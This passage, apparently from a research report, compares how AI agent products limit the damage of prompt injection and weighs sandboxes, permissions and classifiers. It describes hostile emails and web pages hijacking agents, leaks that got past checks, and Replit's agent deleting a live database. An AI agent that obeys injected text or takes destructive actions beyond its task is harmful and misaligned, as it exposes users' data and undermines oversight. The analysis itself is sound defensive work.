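| Claude Code | Commands that match a "deny" rule don't run | A model that makes a foreseeable mistake | The rule matches the command's wording | Most other commands, which a classifier approves |
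| Gemini in Chrome, December 2025 design | The agent can act only on listed sites | A hostile web page | The list contains only relevant sites | What goes on the list, and most actions on those sites |
| Comet, end of 2025 | No containment documented | Not stated | Not stated | Nearly everything |
| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode (optional) | Browsing sends no live requests to outside sites | Anyone trying to extract data | No administrator has reopened a route | Whether the answer is accurate |
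| Muse | Outgoing actions need a matching permission, and the agent never holds real credentials | A hijacked agent | The user grants narrow permissions | How broad each permission is |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot retrieves only what its user may open | A curious colleague | Permissions and labels are correct | How a stranger's email affects an answer |
| MCP server with authorization (optional) | The server accepts only tokens issued for it | Someone with no token, or with one for another server | The developer implemented the checks correctly | What the agent does with a valid token |
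| OpenClaw | Unknown senders and devices need the owner's approval | Strangers who contact the gateway | The pairing checks work | Everything the agent does with what it reads |
| FIDES, for comparison | Calls that break the label policy don't run | Anyone who controls outside content | Labels, policies and tool descriptions are right | The wording of answers, and any approvals |

Many of these limits are real, but they address other threats. The controls listed for Copilot, MCP and OpenClaw don't protect against a stranger whose text the agent reads while working for its authorized user. Vendors mostly adapted controls they already had for people and programs.

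Codex, Lockdown Mode, Muse and Chrome's list of sites all limit what a hijacked model can do, but FIDES is the only entry in which the decision depends on where the data came from.

### How common the controls are

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, on which businesses build their own agents. Eight of the fields for each product concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents (University of Cambridge, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*).

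The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The share of empty entries was 66% for enterprise platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications.

| What public sources showed | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Sandboxing or a virtual machine | 9 |
| Limits on what tools may do, in consumer products | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection, in consumer products | 7 |
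| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |

The nine products with documented sandboxing were mainly developer tools and browser agents. The researchers found no containment for Comet beyond measures against prompt injection.

These figures measure public documentation and don't show which protections work in practice. Staufer and colleagues read public material and looked around some of the interfaces, but didn't test how any agent behaved. "None found" in the Index means they found no public information. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. A product may therefore have a sandbox that its developer never described.

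Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, yet its sandbox was off by default. An empty entry for known incidents may mean only that nobody has reported one. The Index supports the narrower claim that, at the end of 2025, a buyer couldn't tell from public sources whether most of these products had hard limits.

Newer counts use different samples. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 agents in June and rated 11% as powerful and well defended, and 40% as powerful and poorly defended. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) adds that 98% had all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

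The report also found no public evidence for 83% of the defences it credited. This is again a finding about disclosure, because vendors may hold confidential evidence. The report claims that sandboxing cuts "residual risk" by about 2.6 times, but that number is a ratio of scores under its own formula, not a count of attacks stopped. The report appears on the website of Adversa AI, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject.

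The source-code study by Barbaste and colleagues found some form of isolation in six of 11 harnesses. Its sample is small, but it is better evidence of what software contains.

Neelou and colleagues rank coding agents near the bottom for defence, although some coding agents have among the best sandboxes. An agent with a good sandbox can still get a low defence score because the score has five components, including output filtering and monitoring. Their coding category also includes services that build whole apps from a prompt.

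### Tasks whose rules nobody can write in advance

An agent chooses its steps as it works, so when the user makes a request, nobody knows the smallest set of permissions the agent will need. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to write a report from approved records. It could draft the report locally or send the records to an outside analysis service. Permission to send the records would fit the second plan exactly but still be too broad, because drafting locally would have disclosed nothing.

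This explains why exact rules are rare, but not why coarse ones are absent, since a coarse rule needn't describe the task. Codex's sandbox confines every command without any information about what the developer asked for. Replit's agent didn't need the power to delete a live database for any reasonable version of its job.

The explanation works best for requests like "sort out my inbox", where reading, deleting and sending may all be legitimate and only the content of a message separates a helpful action from a harmful one. Yan's participants faced a mild form of this problem when they wrote rules for a simulated assistant, and they mostly chose "ask".

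### Lost usefulness and too many prompts

Hard limits can stop an agent from finishing its work, as CaMeL and FIDES did with older models. They can also get in the way of routine work. The Frontier Model Forum points out that granting a permission for one task and revoking it right afterwards suits a single errand but works poorly for a job that updates a calendar from the inbox every day.

That trade-off has become smaller, at least in research, as Prudentia's results with GPT-5 showed. Neelou and colleagues rated 11% of agents as both powerful and well defended, which also suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed. Most of those agents are enterprise products, which inherited separate customer environments and role-based access from platforms that predate their AI features.

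The loss of usefulness was a good reason not to ship a system like CaMeL in 2025, but it is a weaker reason now. It was never much of a reason to leave out easily added limits on actions that few tasks require, such as permanently deleting a production environment.

Vendors stopped relying on users to check every action because of approval fatigue. A sandbox and a classifier both reduce the number of prompts, so fatigue doesn't explain which one vendors chose. Anthropic's sandbox removed most prompts in internal use, and Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Anthropic nevertheless made the classifier the default in Claude Code and left the sandbox optional.

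Most products may rely on soft trust partly because some programs fail inside a sandbox, while a classifier lets an approved command run as it normally would. A classifier can also distinguish between actions that look the same to a sandbox, such as a harmless upload and one that overwrites a team's shared history. These are reasons to add a classifier to a sandbox, but they don't show that a classifier is an adequate substitute for one.

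### Permissions that are too coarse

Sometimes the developer can't enforce the right limit because the outside service doesn't offer it. Wei and Xiong trace a decision to let an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The decision becomes a credential that allows sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Every check works as designed, but none enforces the original restriction.

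Limits on individual agents don't limit the task as a whole either. If a user wants one item and two agents each have permission to make one purchase, they could buy two.

This is one of the better explanations, because an agent's developer can't solve the problem alone. ceLLMate has the same difficulty because it needs websites to cooperate.

Narrower permissions often exist, but people don't use them, as with GitHub's single-project tokens. Microsoft runs both Copilot and the mailbox, so another company's coarse permissions can't explain its reliance on soft trust. In these cases, convenience probably explains more than coarse permissions do.

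### Commercial pressure

Companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a default, so claims of commercial pressure are hard to test, and the evidence is mostly indirect. Neelou and colleagues say that the controls that would contain an agent tend to be off, optional or available only to customers who pay more.

Neelou told Help Net Security that coding agents and computer-use agents are self-serve products that "usually bypass procurement gates". If employees adopt a product before anyone examines it, its developer gains little from security features that make it slower or harder to set up. Office copilots and business-process agents, which companies more often buy after a compliance review, were among the best-defended classes. Buyers' demands may explain this, but those products also inherited older platform controls, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

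*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among priorities for AI security. According to the report, cost, integration and limited organisational capacity can delay a fix even when one exists. It also calls for public investment in security that individual companies can't justify commercially. That recommendation mainly concerns threats from hostile states, so it does little to explain why an email assistant has no recipient list. Some of the report's authors work for companies that could sell more if clients adopted its recommendations.

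Engineering effort is easier to observe. Barbaste and colleagues found that operating-system sandboxing is among the features that take the most code, at several thousand lines when developers build it themselves. But developers can instead reuse Anthropic's sandbox software, as one of Pi's optional extensions does, so small teams now have less reason to omit sandboxing.

### Responsibility passed to customers

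*Beyond Training* (2026), which compares what four AI vendors provide to developers, gives more direct evidence that vendors leave hard limits for their customers to implement. Anthropic's computer-use tool comes with an example that runs in a container, but the customer has to provide the actual sandbox. Anthropic's shell tool defines the format of a command, and the customer has to supply the environment it runs in.

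By the paper's count, only OpenAI offers a sandbox for agents as a service of its own, while the other three publish guidance. This count is strict, because Google also provides sandboxed code execution and a network perimeter that customers can set up.

Similarly, seven of the 13 enterprise platforms in the Index have documented guardrails that customers can configure but no documented sandboxing. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents from templates, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

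A reasonable argument for this division of labour is that the customer knows which database is live and who may receive a contract, and the vendor doesn't. Neelou compares this to cloud computing, where the provider secures the platform and the customer secures what it builds there. Staufer and colleagues observe, however, that the platform vendor can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect the underlying model, so neither fully understands the finished agent.

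The argument justifies asking customers to write the policy, but not shipping with weak limits until they do. Neelou and colleagues found that the gap between a product's score as shipped and its score as configured could exceed the differences between whole classes of agent. The cloud comparison also doesn't fit someone who installs OpenClaw at home, since she has no security team to do her share of the work.

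### Confidence in better models

Developers seem to be relying more on what models have learned. In April 2026, coding harnesses commonly included a rule against committing code (saving a change to the project's history) unless the user asked. By July, the instructions for Codex's newest models no longer included that rule. Barbaste and colleagues attribute such changes to models having learned the norm in training.

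That change replaced one kind of soft trust with another, and Codex kept its sandbox. Claude Code relies more on a model's judgement. Soldani reports that, from version 2.1.283, new terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless the user's settings override this.

Attack success rates fell far enough during 2026 to justify some of this confidence. But the companies don't say they expect models to solve the problem. Anthropic wrote in May that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", and OpenAI has been just as cautious. They appear to believe the remaining risk is acceptable, but that depends on the task. The risk is easier to accept for edits to a project with a saved history than for payments.

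Products in 2025 relied on soft trust even though attackers who adapted to a defence still beat most published defences, so better models can't explain that reliance either.

### Why sandboxes reached coding agents first

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox is effective only if all the relevant effects pass through it. Coding agents nearly meet that condition because they mostly change files and run programs on one computer, and the operating system already controls both. An email assistant's most important actions happen on a mail server, and a local sandbox can only allow or block the assistant's connection to it.

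According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), sandboxes catch hostile code, file tampering, data sent over the network and excessive resource use. They don't enforce spending limits or lists of approved recipients, and they don't stop an ordinary-looking request with harmful details. Sandboxes catch the main dangers of a coding agent, but the dangers they miss matter most for an assistant that handles mail or money.

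Coding agents also had practical advantages. The components for sandboxing them already existed. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* notes that Apple's Seatbelt, which Cursor uses, also underlies Chrome's sandbox. Much coding work needs only the project folder. Developers usually keep a history of their files, so they can undo many of the mistakes an agent makes inside the sandbox, and they can often understand a request for wider access.

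Developers have tried the same approach with more general agents. IronClaw runs an agent's tools in WebAssembly, a confined environment where they can access one workspace and permitted web addresses. That protection doesn't cover tools the agent calls through an MCP server. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox, which closes most of that gap but still leaves mail and spending to other controls.

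Like coding agents, some other agents had isolation early on. ChatGPT agent ran in a hosted virtual computer in 2025, and the Index also records sandboxing for browser agents. But isolation doesn't protect online accounts, where a browser agent can do much of its harm. It protects against a much larger share of the harm a coding agent could do.

### Whether hard limits spread when they let agents do more

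Judging by the coding agents, hard limits seem to spread where they let an agent do more unattended. Cursor says it decided against "extremely granular allowlist functionality" and built a sandbox so that its agent could run commands automatically, without network access. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists limited autonomy, approval fatigue and lost productivity as reasons for sandboxing.

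Zed, another code editor, now sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools by default. The agent can ask for temporary wider access, but not for write access to the `.git` folder, which Codex also protects.

Vendors wrote these explanations to promote a feature, so they may overstate how much security and convenience coincide. But the designs support the explanations, because commands that stay inside the boundary run without a prompt.

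Demand for autonomy evidently favours whatever removes permission prompts, and a hard limit is only one way to do that. Claude Code is the most important example of another way, since a classifier lets it work unattended for long stretches. OpenClaw runs commands unattended by default, with neither a classifier nor a hard limit.

Other hard limits have spread without giving the agent more freedom. Lockdown Mode removes features, and Microsoft's block on external email stops Copilot from reading messages that many users want it to read. Both are off by default. Copilot's access checks are always on, but they rely on a system that Microsoft built for people long before Copilot.

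These cases better fit a narrower inference, that developers tend to turn on a hard limit by default when it replaces prompts or when the platform already has it, and to offer it as an option when it mainly takes something away. Chrome's list of sites doesn't fit well, since Google planned it as a default mainly for security. With so few products, the pattern is at most a tendency.

Hard limits might spread next to places where they help the people who want more automation as well as the security team. For example, if a payment service checked each payment against the approved invoices, a company could let an agent pay small bills overnight.

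### Combining controls or designing for the worst case

The Frontier Model Forum argues for using both kinds of control in its June 2026 brief. Fixed limits on files, networks and tools determine how much damage a failure can do, and classifiers catch some attacks that those limits would allow.

The Forum represents companies that build these agents, so it has an interest in guidance that leaves room for useful products. Its case for layers is still sound, since EchoLeak and the Claude Cowork leak both got past checks written in ordinary code. Anthropic says containment has taken most of its engineering effort in this area and produced many of its most surprising security failures. The Forum also warns that human approval may create only an illusion of oversight when people click through the prompts.

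In a December 2025 article, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in effect advises designers to assume that a prompt injection will succeed, though he doesn't say so outright. If a model can call a tool, he says designers should consider what could happen if an attacker had direct access to that tool. They should then limit what the system can do, using safeguards that don't depend on a language model.

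He also recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Once the inbox assistant had read the stranger's email, it could do only what the stranger was entitled to do, so it couldn't forward the contract. It also couldn't check the user's calendar before proposing a meeting time, which is the kind of lost usefulness that concerns the Forum.

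David C suggests some soft measures, such as marking outside text to make attacks harder. He also suggests logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. He is wary of filters that look for known phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, and of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear, and they differ most over what to do when the safeguards aren't enough. The Forum asks deployers to weigh restrictions against usability, while David C says a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

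Wei and Xiong take a stricter position than either, arguing that authorization, not model alignment, should control an agent. They mapped 55 recent systems onto their own model and found strong solutions to individual problems, but no system that covered all of them. They haven't measured how their model performs in deployment, so the full alternative to soft trust remains a design.

David C's approach of setting hard limits before adding classifiers is better. The hard limits determine the worst outcome, so the designer knows how much harm a missed attack could do, and a classifier can then make that outcome less likely. If a developer starts with a powerful agent and adds classifiers until the attack success rate looks acceptable, the worst outcome is still as bad as it was. The Forum's brief allows either order, and a company in a hurry will probably start with the powerful agent and add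 classifiers.

David C worries that agents will repeat the history of SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it became rare only after a decade of breaches had pushed developers towards better defaults. The comparison is too hopeful in one respect, because web developers had a complete fix that took almost nothing away from users, while agent developers have only partial fixes, many of which remove something users want.
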